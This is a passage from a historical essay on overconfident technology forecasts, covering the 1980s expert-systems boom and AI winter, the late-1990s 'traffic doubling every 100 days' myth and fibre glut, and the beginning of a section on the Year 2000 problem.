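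Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains where these promises came from, drawing on a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it foolish to commit to particular applications when nobody could predict how the technology would develop. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed he needed such commitments to get a larger budget, because "technology base" meant little outside computing. The most specific claims about machine intelligence were therefore made to justify a budget request, despite a specialist's doubts. DARPA spent over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. That money also paid for work on chips and faster computers.

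John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 1983. In a draft of his *First AAAI presidential message* that year, he warned that AI as a science "won't support all the expected applications".

### The 1984 panel

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on this worry at the AAAI's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. The six speakers included Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the session, and John McDermott, who had built XCON.

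| Speaker | Position | Expectation | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott | Yale University | A collapse was possible within five years, but unlikely | Researchers should discipline themselves and educate the public |
| Mitchell Waldrop | Reporter, *Science* | Sensational coverage would blow over, but the public's fears were as strong as its hopes | Researchers should decide what a good story would be, and take a position on jobs and privacy |
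| Roger Schank | Yale University | Weak AI groups in big companies would fail and turn the government against the field | Ask every company what it expects and when, and hold a separate conference for science |
| Ron Ohlander | DARPA | Some makers of machines and expert systems would go under, but government funding would last and probably grow | Doubted that much could be done |
| B. Chandrasekaran | Ohio State University | An "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble | List what AI can already do, leave that to others, and return to research |
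| John McDermott | Carnegie Mellon University | Disappointed customers would learn from it and carry on | None |

In Drew McDermott's worst case, DARPA's vehicles would fail to move, the Japanese government would get out of computing, every start-up would fail, the large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to get money. Some people already called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

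Schank worried about corporations such as Exxon and Schlumberger and did not care what the public or the press believed. These companies had set up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book about AI. He thought that when the groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials far above DARPA. Chandrasekaran worried about how people judged the programs themselves. They saw a program with a few hundred rules do something useful and concluded that 30,000 rules would do proportionately more, though nobody had worked out which problems rules could solve.

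John McDermott did not see why disappointment should end the funding. The businesses he dealt with were cautious, and he was often the one who suggested a more ambitious system. An audience member replied that the companies relying on a book and a tutorial did have high expectations, and that they held much of the money. Another asked for the names of successful systems other than XCON. McDermott named several, including the Drilling Advisor, but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them or how much they saved.

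Schank and John McDermott both had companies but disagreed, mainly about how customers would react, so financial interest doesn't explain who was worried. Nobody on the panel had data on customers' reactions. A man from a large corporation said his group was trying to drop the word "AI" and was already moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" to keep expectations down. This kind of renaming was part of Drew McDermott's worst case, and it had begun before the AI winter.

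### Why the systems disappointed

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer first interviews a specialist, then writes rules, runs them on test cases and asks the specialist about the errors. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a set of recollections of the industry, points out that this assumed the rules already existed in the expert's head. XCON's rules largely did, or were in the manuals, because DEC's own engineers had designed the machines. But an experienced doctor may make the right diagnosis without being able to state a rule for it.

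The cost of acquiring knowledge also hurt the companies that sold shells, which were expert systems that customers had to fill with knowledge themselves. In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), Senator argues that customers wanted programs that already contained the knowledge of their trade, since acquiring it was most of the cost.

A finished system could fail when a case fell outside its rules. McCarthy called such systems "brittle". Suppose the manufacturer in the example above begins to sell a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 still adds a separate controller, and Rule 3 may then add a cabinet to hold it. A clerk would see the mistake, but the program has only its rules, and it presents a wrong answer in the same form as a right one.

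Doug Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, tried to fix the brittleness of expert systems by writing down common-sense knowledge. He estimated that his project, Cyc, would need about 2,000 person-years of work, after which it could learn the rest by reading. According to Haigh, Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat did not achieve his grand vision.

Even expert systems that worked needed constant maintenance, which Polit thought was probably their largest cost. The DEC engineers who took over XCON needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it alone. XCON had about 1,000 rules by then and 2,500 by about 1983. Wright (1993) cites estimates of as many as 6,000 rules, and DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed every year. If the rules changed at the same rate, a system with 6,000 of them would have needed about ten rewritten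 or replaced every working day.

Adding rules also turned out to be harder than it might seem. On average, each rule in the 1980 version of XCON could follow any of three others and lead to any of three more, so changing one rule could affect others. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) recommended the direct style of programming used in the early systems only where the knowledge was small in scale and seldom changed, and XCON no longer met either condition.

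Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the $40 million that DEC claimed to save. DEC could afford this because it sold large numbers of complicated machines. A company with a smaller problem needed similar skills but had less to gain from them, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages.

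### The AI winter

Makers of specialised computers were among the first to suffer. Most AI programs were written in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. built workstations with processors designed for it. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, and these improved faster and cost much less. Wikipedia dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987.

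Some customers stayed with expert systems even as the specialised suppliers struggled. In its review of 1989, the trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* found that most sellers of Lisp machines, Lisp software and expert system tools had had three hard years. IBM, DEC and Sun, which sold ordinary computers to companies using expert systems, were doing well and expected more such sales in the 1990s.

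Governments withdrew funding too. DARPA ended its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987 and shifted its focus to high-performance numerical computing. The Japanese project continued until 1992, when the ministry ended its main phase and released the software for free. The project's engineers had built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but few people outside the project had a use for them.

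Haigh slightly overstates the case in writing that the disaster took place just as Drew McDermott had described it. The vehicle failed in the time McDermott described, but the Japanese government did not pull out early, and some of the start-ups lasted for years. Two of the best known, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation, kept going until larger firms bought them in the late 1990s. Ohlander correctly expected some suppliers to go under, but he also expected DARPA's support to hold, and it did not.

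Some of the work DARPA funded was worthwhile. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* argues that it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, given how many different aims it had. Its speech recognition research progressed well and drew on lessons from an earlier programme, on which DARPA had spent $3 million a year for five years in the 1970s. One system in that programme came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand, and DARPA ended the work amid arguments over the result. According to the National Academies, the new programme had annual tests, with rules that DARPA and the researchers had agreed on.

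Many histories count this as the second AI winter. They date the first from about 1973, when a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to cut its funding and DARPA became stricter in the United States. Haigh argues that the first winter did not happen, because the number of AI researchers grew steadily through the 1970s. The National Academies partly support him, writing that DARPA's funding for the leading American laboratories hardly fell, though officials demanded more reports and more tangible results. Haigh thinks the real winter began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades, while Senator says it ended in the mid-1990s.

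The best evidence of what happened to the programs comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill took commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987 and traced them by telephone. Most had fallen out of use between 1987 and 1992, and about a third were still thriving. Analysts had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that.

Gill found that most of the abandoned systems had not failed for technical or economic reasons. Users had not accepted them, their developers had left, the handover to maintenance had gone badly, or the company's priorities had changed. But managerial problems are hard to separate from technical ones here, because a program that specialists must continually rewrite will suffer more than most when they leave. Gill also did not compare expert systems with ordinary business software of the same age, much of which companies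 abandon too, so we cannot tell from the figures how unusual a survival rate of one third was.

Expert systems remained in use. The National Academies cite a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems and a North American market of roughly $250 million. Database companies such as Oracle built rules into their products, and the founders of Trilogy learned from XCON and sold similar software. *If It Works, It's Not AI*, the title of Phillips's 1999 thesis on AI start-ups, is an old joke in the field about this kind of success.

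### Simon's forecasts

Feigenbaum does not fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who produce knowledge about a technology are less sure of it than the people who rely on their work. He had built expert systems himself and was also their most effective promoter. One explanation is that he knew first-hand how to build them in a laboratory, but hardly anyone had yet collected data on how they performed in companies.

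Feigenbaum had been a student of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, whose forecasts are the best-known example of an insider expecting too much too soon. Simon had reason to be confident, because in 1956 a program he had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw proved theorems from a standard work on logic. In a 1957 lecture, which he and Newell published in 1958, he predicted that four things would happen within ten years.

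- *A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.* IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, 40 years after the lecture. It never held the official title. It also relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions, while Simon had hoped to imitate the selective way people think.
- *A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.* The earliest strong case is from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Whether that theorem was important is debatable, but programs have since proved others that clearly are.
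- *A computer would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value.* This has no clear date, because critics disagree. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach, but an audience is not a panel of critics.
- *Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.* This has not happened.

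In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed in 1985, the year after the Austin panel, and machines still could not do all of that work in 2026.

Simon was right about chess and theorems, but wrong by a factor of about four on the time they would take. That error matters to anyone who funds research or buys shares on a ten-year promise. Schank made a similar admission in Austin. Ten years earlier, the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it in ten years. He now said he might not manage it in fifty. His programs of the 1970s had tried to understand short stories. By the early 2020s, about a decade before the fifty years were up, language models were answering questions about almost any kind of story.

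## The Internet traffic myth and the dot-com boom, 1995 to 2002

In the late 1990s, executives, journalists and officials kept repeating that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Unlike Simon's forecasts, which nobody could check when he made them, this claim was about the present. Traffic had grown at about that rate in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it was doubling only about once a year. Companies kept building for the faster rate until about 2001, and most of the optical fibre they laid went unused.

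Until the end of 1994, there was little dispute about how much traffic the Internet carried. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for the Internet's American backbone (the long-distance lines that join local networks together) and counted the data crossing it. Commercial carriers then took over and did not publish their figures. One of the largest was UUNet, which soon became part of the telephone company WorldCom.

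### How one firm's capacity became everyone's traffic

UUNet measured the size of its network by multiplying the speed of each line by its length and adding up the results. The unit was the OC12-mile, a mile of line carrying 622 megabits per second, so a mile of line four times as fast counted as four. In *The future of the Internet*, a talk at Stanford University, UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell (2000), explained that the company meant this total when it spoke of capacity doubling every four months or so. His slides showed the total rising from 5,281 OC12-miles in mid-1997 to 38,485 a year later and 268,794 in mid-1999. That is roughly a sevenfold increase each year, and doubling every four months would be eightfold, so the claim about UUNet's capacity was close to true for those two years.

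Traffic, the amount of data that customers send, grew much more slowly than capacity. O'Dell explained the gap in a November 2000 email, which network engineers passed around in the thread *RE: pretty cool paper re "myth of Internet growth numbers"* (2000). If a single line joins two towns and they exchange twice as much data, the carrier needs twice the capacity. In a national network, any computer may request data from any other, and the popular destinations keep changing, so the carrier must keep spare capacity on many routes. O'Dell estimated that when the traffic entering UUNet's network doubled in a year, capacity had to double about every four months.

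That can only hold for a short time. Capacity that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. If traffic only doubles each year, the lines end each year a quarter as full as they began it, and after three years they are a sixty-fourth as full, unless the data travel further and further. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, did more than anyone to investigate the growth claims. He worked backwards from O'Dell's statement to the Stanford audience that UUNet's network grew a millionfold in six years, or tenfold a year. At that rate, he calculated in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), the company would have had about five OC12-miles in mid-1994. That equals some 2,000 miles of T1, a much slower grade of line, which is too little for a single coast-to-coast connection.

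The word "capacity" soon dropped out of the claim. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2002), Dreazen traced the 100-day figure to a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi, which quoted O'Dell on a "capacity crunch" and gave his estimate that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. Inktomi sold software that stored copies of popular web pages close to their readers, so it stood to gain if customers expected the lines to fill up. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), an industry association found an earlier source, a WorldCom press release from February 1997.

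In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues. The report attributed it to UUNet in the chapter on building the Internet. The introduction, which more people read, left out UUNet and stated that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". An endnote cited the Inktomi paper and defined traffic as all the bits going across the network. The Associated Press reported the claim and attributed it to "the government".

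After that, people with something to sell could cite an official source. The same month Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, recommended the new fibre carrier Level 3 and compared bandwidth to an attic, saying that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Late in 2000 Level 3's chief executive, James Crowe, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that this proved fibre would run short. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book that year that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Two years later Hundt told Dreazen that the markets had been wrong to believe such growth would last forever.

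UUNet's executives disagreed with one another. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told *The Washington Post* that Internet usage had doubled every three months for the past five years. Two months later O'Dell wrote that UUNet's traffic doubled once a year.

### Did anyone lie?

WorldCom officials conceded to Dreazen that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days. They said the figure referred to the total capacity of UUNet's backbone and that the company had never meant to mislead anyone. Vint Cerf, an architect of the early Internet and by then a WorldCom executive, called the figure "an honest characterization" of the demand UUNet was seeing from its customers.

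Odlyzko, who had spent years attacking the myth, supplied some of the best evidence for this defence. In *Re: off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network operators, he wrote that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's Internet business, had mostly been talking about capacity, and only about UUNet's. At a conference in May 1998, Sidgmore had said fairly plainly that UUNet was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When the telecoms engineer Bob Lucky then asked about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the mismatch.

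Jessica Yu, a former UUNet engineer, remembered the figure differently. She thought it described UUNet's traffic, measured over some period, and argued that basing a forecast on an unusual period is a mistake rather than a deception.

Other evidence counts against the company. Boyne's "Internet usage" cannot mean one firm's capacity. The journalist Chan, in *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan*, got the impression from an interview that the Internet itself was doubling in size every 3.5 months. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. O'Dell probably believed what he said, but the misunderstanding was profitable, and the company let it stand for more than three years. WorldCom was also falsifying its accounts during part of this time, which isn't evidence about traffic but makes its denials harder to accept.

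### Odlyzko's check

The claim could be tested without knowing anything about UUNet. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* started from the end of 1994, when the backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and supposed that traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000.

- Four doublings a year multiply traffic by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.
- Six years of this multiply it by 16⁶, which is almost 17 million.
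- Fifteen terabytes times 17 million is about 250 million terabytes a month.
- Divided among 500 million Internet users, a generous estimate for the whole world, that is half a terabyte each. Spread over the 2.6 million seconds in a month, it comes to about 1.5 megabits per second for every user, day and night.

Most of these users had modems that carried at most 28 kilobits per second. Odlyzko estimated that they were online for less than an hour a day and received about 5 kilobits per second while connected, which averages about 0.2 kilobits per second over 24 hours. If the myth had been true, the average user would have had to receive about 7,000 times as much. Business use could not have made up the difference, because at most companies the entire staff shared a line of 1.5 megabits per second or less.

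The popular version of the claim, that traffic doubled every 100 days rather than every three months, implies slightly slower growth. Traffic would grow by a factor of about 12.5 a year and 3.9 million over six years, and each user would average about 0.36 megabits per second around the clock, still 13 times what a modem could deliver.

Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) compiled the figures for actual traffic in *Growth of the Internet*. In the table below, the growth column uses the middle of each range, and the last column compounds that growth from their 1994 figure.

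| December | Traffic on US backbones (terabytes a month) | Growth over the year | If it had doubled every 100 days from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 100% | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 120% | |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 89% | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 96% | 16.3 |
| 1995 | unknown | unknown | 200 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold in two years | 2,600 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 117% | 32,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 100% | 400,000 |
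| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 100% | 5 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 112% | 64 million |

The figures up to 1994 are measurements, and the later ones are estimates, so their ranges are wide. The two researchers used "doubling each year" to mean anything between 70% and 150% growth. This uncertainty is very small compared with the error in the myth. The traffic implied by the myth was too high by less than a factor of two at the end of 1996, but by a factor of 2,000 or 3,000 at the end of 2000.

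Coffman and Odlyzko also tested Grubman's claim that new capacity, like an attic, fills up quickly. In May 1998 JANET, the network that connects British universities, doubled the capacity of its link to North America. A press release a few days later reported that afternoon usage was already above 80 of the 90 megabits per second available, and cited this as proof of suppressed demand. However, JANET's published daily totals had risen by less than a third. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its link to the United States at the end of 1998 and had a brief spurt of traffic, but its traffic grew steadily at 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001.

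### Why the correction changed so little

Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) disputed the government's figure in October 1998, six months after the Commerce Department's report, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, published in the online journal *First Monday*. They estimated that traffic had grown by about 100% in 1997, after a hundredfold rise over the previous two years. They also noted that the Inktomi paper behind the government's figure had used no data later than the end of 1996, when the spurt was ending.

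Coffman and Odlyzko had little data to work from, which weakened their estimate. Optica, a learned society for optics, explains in its history of the field that AT&T published its traffic figures when it was a monopoly, to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Once carriers had to compete, they kept their figures secret, and none of them knew the total. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore estimated it in pieces. About 20 million American households had accounts, were online for an average of 25 hours a month and received 5 kilobits per second, which makes roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so total traffic had to be at least twice that. They then compared the result with traffic at the public exchange points where carriers handed data to one another. The estimate had a large margin of error, and UUNet's executives could claim to know better because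 they ran one of the biggest networks.

The spurt of 1995 and 1996 also made the myth believable, particularly to people who had lived through it. Odlyzko later asked network operators what they had thought at the time and posted their answers as *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010). Those who had joined the industry late, or worked for small providers, had tended to take the figure seriously. One of them remembered a business whose traffic grew a thousandfold in two years. Engineers at the large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that the figure was false, because they could see the traffic their companies exchanged with UUNet and talked to the same equipment suppliers.

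They did not say so in public. Some felt that it would be disloyal to criticise a member of a small profession in front of outsiders. Managers at one backbone company, Genuity, decided that admitting to slower growth might make investors think it was losing market share. The myth also helped engineers get money from their own bosses. Customers of AT&T's Internet service noticed that its managers were claiming tenfold growth while AT&T's own researchers had measured a doubling. The managers, who had not heard of the research, called in Odlyzko late in 2000. He convinced them, but many at the meeting seemed disappointed, even though the true figure was good news for AT&T. Its own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling.

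The traffic myth fits MacKenzie's certainty trough better than the expert systems boom does. The engineers who handled the data were doubtful, while the analysts, executives and regulators who relied on someone else's figure were certain. Several consultancies had estimated that traffic was closer to doubling each year, and a joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey reached the same conclusion. Investors who looked for this evidence could have found it.

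Odlyzko (2010), in *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, called gullibility the principal cause of bubbles and noted that the authorities who might have stepped in were often among the most gullible. He therefore wanted an objective measure of gullibility. Odlyzko (2020), in *An undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is*, suggested that an index might include how many people fall for emails about a forgotten inheritance, what profits passive investors expect, and how many new ventures copy others and have promoters with no record of success. He thought such an index might warn of a bubble earlier than measures of debt, because investors' hopes rise before lenders extend credit.

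The index was still a proposal in 2020, and the traffic myth suggests a problem with it. Professionals lost most of the money, and they may delete emails promising an inheritance and still believe Grubman. Expected profits would probably have been the better signal in 1999, but they are hard to interpret during a boom because nobody yet knows that they are too high.

### The glut and the crash

According to Odlyzko's figures, carriers in the United States increased the length of their long-distance fibre about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. New equipment also multiplied what a fibre could carry by about 100, by sending many colours of light down a single strand, each carrying its own stream of data. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

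The fourfold figure is easy to reproduce. At the end of 1997 the Internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45%, growing by 10% a year, and companies' private data networks used the other 45%, growing by 40% a year. If the 1997 total is set at 100 units, then over four years the Internet grew from 10 units to 160, private networks from 45 to about 173 and telephone calls from 45 to about 66, for a total of roughly 400. If Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the total would have reached about 250,000 units. Even a 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been far too little, so the builders were being cautious given what they believed.

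The most quoted figure, that only 2.7% of installed American fibre was in use in 2002, exaggerates the waste. Fibre is cheap compared with rights of way and digging, so a sensible carrier buries many spare strands and adds the lasers later. A fairer measure is the share of fully equipped capacity in use, which Shing Yin, an analyst at the consultancy RHK, put at between 5% and 15% in comments to Laser Focus World. Some 40 companies had built backbones, many of them parallel. Odlyzko estimated that all the Internet traffic on American backbones in late 2002 would have fitted on a single fibre with room to spare, if it had all been going the same way.

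Global Crossing, which laid a cable under the Atlantic, had correctly planned for traffic to double about once a year, but it still went bankrupt. Rivals who believed in the faster rate laid their own cables, and the price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before Dreazen's article. Most of the American long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy, including 360networks, XO Communications and, in July 2002, WorldCom itself. Odlyzko estimated that unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to a passage from *The Economist* quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003).

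Technology shares rose by 800% between 1995 and March 2000 and then lost more than 80% of their value, according to ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*. Shares in Corning, which makes optical fibre, rose from about $12 in 1995 to more than $100 in 2000, then fell to about $2 in 2002. Level 3 lost more than 95% of its value but survived with the help of $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett. The damage fell mainly on those who had built or equipped the networks. Total revenues from telecoms services kept rising throughout, as Odlyzko noted in *What caused the telecom crash*.

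It is less clear how much the myth contributed to the wider dot-com boom. Odlyzko thought it might have helped, because in a market that grows 16-fold a year the first company to enter may be unbeatable, and so worth any price. Investors did reason this way about online retailers such as eToys and the grocery delivery company Webvan, both of which were bankrupt by the summer of 2001. But these companies failed because serving each customer cost them too much, and people could have overestimated them without having heard the myth. The evidence that the myth was a cause is much stronger for the fibre companies, whose executives cited it.

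### Stoll and Metcalfe

Two well-known specialists expected too little of the Internet. One was Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had become famous for tracking a hacker through a California laboratory's computers in the 1980s. In February 1995 *Newsweek* published his essay arguing that the online world would disappoint. He thought that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that no network would change how government worked. He mocked the idea that people would soon buy books over the Internet. He wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the Internet did in a month, that there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and that a computer network had no salespeople. When he looked up the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he had to sort through a heap of irrelevant files.

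Most of this was accurate as a description of 1995. Online shopping was still less than 1% of American retail sales in 1998, according to the Commerce Department. Stoll's mistake was to treat the faults as permanent when many people had good reason to fix them. Within a few years browsers could encrypt card numbers, Google had made searching much easier, and customer reviews had partly replaced advice from salespeople. Amazon's book sales grew from less than $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997. Stoll's forecast about newspapers also failed, though it took longer. He later admitted that the essay had been a howler.

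His book of the same year, *Silicon Snake Oil*, contains a better argument. Elon University's collection of early Internet predictions includes a passage where Stoll notes that the number of machines on the network was doubling every year, and that at this rate everyone on earth would be connected in 2003. He called this impossible and concluded that such growth could not last long. This is the same kind of reasoning as Odlyzko's, and it was right. The number of connected computers roughly doubled again in the year to July 1996 but grew by only about half in the year after that. The Internet was still important despite its slower growth, because it was already large, with more than 100 million users by the end of 1997.

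In December 1995, Robert Metcalfe predicted in his column in the trade magazine *InfoWorld* that the Internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. Metcalfe had co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and founded the equipment company 3Com. Among other reasons, he thought that providers charging a flat monthly rate could not pay for the capacity that continued growth would need. He promised to eat the column if he was wrong.

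The Internet did not collapse. It had serious failures, and the worst came in August 1996, when America Online, then the largest provider, was down for 19 hours. But the failures were local or brief, and traffic kept growing. At a conference in April 1997, Metcalfe put the column in a blender with water and ate it in front of the audience.

Metcalfe was closer to being right about capacity than his retraction suggests. Several of the engineers who wrote to Odlyzko in 2010 said that the 1997 slowdown was partly due to a shortage of capacity, because manufacturers could not yet make routers fast enough for the traffic and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. Metcalfe was most wrong about investment. He expected investors to provide too little money for the network to grow, but within three years they were providing far too much. His forecast was also much easier to judge than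 Stoll's because it had a date and named an event.

The Commerce Department report that gave the traffic myth official backing also mentioned that some experts expected a billion people to be online by 2005, which was about right. Much of the fibre laid around 2000 probably never carried data, because better fibre came on the market, but some carriers pulled the newer fibre through empty ducts they had buried at the same time as the old. The Nasdaq share index, which includes most of the big American technology companies, did not return to its March 2000 level until 2015. Shares in Cisco, whose routers carried much of the traffic, did not do so until December 2025, when several billion people were online.

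## The Year 2000 problem

During the fibre boom, companies and governments spent a comparable sum repairing old software. Many programs stored a year as two digits, and nobody was sure what they would do when "99" became "00". People called this the Year 2000 problem, Y2K or the millennium bug. Some forecasters expected a recession, and a few expected society to break down. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why.

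### The fault and its repair

In the 1960s a punched card held 72 characters of data and computer memory was very expensive, so programmers saved space by leaving the "19" out of years. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that programmers had expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000. But newer programs had to exchange data with the older ones, so two-digit years remained in use.

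The magazine Government Technology gave the example of someone born in 1954. In 1999 a program works out this person's age as 99 − 54 = 45. In 2000 it gets 00 − 54 = −54 instead of 46.

The same error affects interest calculations. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 in 1995 at 5% simple interest, or $50 a year. In 1999 the program counts 99 − 95 = 4 years and charges $200. In 2000 it counts 00 − 95 = −95 years and calculates interest of −$4,750 instead of $250. The program might then credit the borrower with the money, reject the record or stop, depending on how it handles negative numbers.

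The obvious repair was to expand the year in every date field to four digits. The New York Review of Books (1999) called this simple in concept but huge and tedious in practice, because date fields could be anywhere in a program. Anyone who changed the layout of a file also had to change every program that read it.

Windowing was cheaper. The programmer leaves the data alone and adds a rule that guesses the century from a "pivot" year such as 30. The program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The age calculation becomes 2000 − 1954 = 46, which is correct. But the program now reads a birth year of 1925 as 2025, and the rule stops working when the date reaches 2030. Two systems with different pivots can also disagree. If one uses 30 and the other 50, the first reads "40" as 1940 and the second as 2040.

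### How the alarm grew

Programmers raised the alarm first. Peter de Jager noticed the two-digit years on his first day as a computer operator at IBM in 1977. He says his managers told him to relax because the problem was 23 years away. In 1993 he published a three-page article called "Doomsday 2000". That year a US missile warning system malfunctioned when testers turned its clocks forward to 1 January 2000, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*.

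People with other interests then took up the warning. The Information Technology Association of America, whose members sold software and repairs, began a campaign in 1995, and its president later told Congress that it had been "the nation's Paul Revere" (ITAA 2000). By 1997 investors could trade a share index named after de Jager. In June 1998 Senator Christopher Dodd, the vice-chairman of the Senate committee, said on television that "you wouldn't want to be in an elevator" on January 1, 2000, or in a plane or a hospital. Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories, has collected such broadcasts.

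Dodd was worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and power stations. Programmers had mostly warned about payrolls, pensions and bank records, which they knew at first hand. Hardly anybody knew how many of the world's 30 to 50 billion chips depended on the date. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's council on the problem, said in an interview published by the State Department that he had asked the chip makers, the power companies and the telephone companies, and none could tell him (International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000).

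In late 1998 and early 1999, specialists projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail, which meant at least a billion failures if there were 50 billion chips. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, put the rate at 0.001%, or about 500,000 chips, based on tests in the last three months of 1999. The earlier estimate was too high by a factor of 2,000 or more. Lifts, Koskinen's favourite example, turned out not to have a problem.

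### Forecasts and polls

Gartner, which sold advice on Year 2000 repairs, estimated that they would cost up to $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) mocked the figure for being almost a tenth of America's national product, although the estimate covered the whole world.

The best-known forecast of economic damage came from Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank. In July 1997, he put the chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 at 30% or more, with the software fault as one of three possible causes (Yardeni, 1997). By March 1998, he was giving television viewers a figure of 40%. He then raised it to 60%, as American Banker reported in *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*, and to 70% in July 1998.

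Yardeni assumed that most systems would be ready but that some important ones would not. He also thought banks might cause a slump in 1999 by refusing to lend to unprepared companies. He based the size of the recession on the 3.7% fall in American output after the 1973 oil crisis, not on any measurement of software failures. Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession* quotes Koskinen, speaking at a conference before the date change, as saying that other economists' consensus was a much smaller loss of 0.2% or 0.3% of American output.

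The most extreme predictions were abbreviated as TEOTWAWKI, "the end of the world as we know it". A Senate panel reported in June 1998 that power failures might hit up to 40% of the country, and some alarmists foresaw riots. *Most Americans Shrugging Off Predictions of Y2K Nightmare*, published in the Los Angeles Times in May 1999, reported that there was still no hard evidence for any of these predictions.

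Technical bodies were calmer but still concerned. A task force of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board called the problem very serious but said it was a matter of managing large systems, which the department knew how to do. In February 1999 the Senate committee said that the data needed to predict the outcome did not exist. It worried that more than 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized companies had not begun work. Better information was available by that autumn. From September the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center forecast few serious disruptions anywhere. In November Koskinen told Congress that the country's basic infrastructure was ready but that ["not every system will be fixed"].

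The public grew calmer as well. The table shows the results of a series of surveys by Gallup (1999).

| Share of Americans who | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 14% | 9% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Thought banking or accounting systems would probably fail | 63% | 55% | 48% | 38% | 34% |
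| Had stockpiled food and water or planned to | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |

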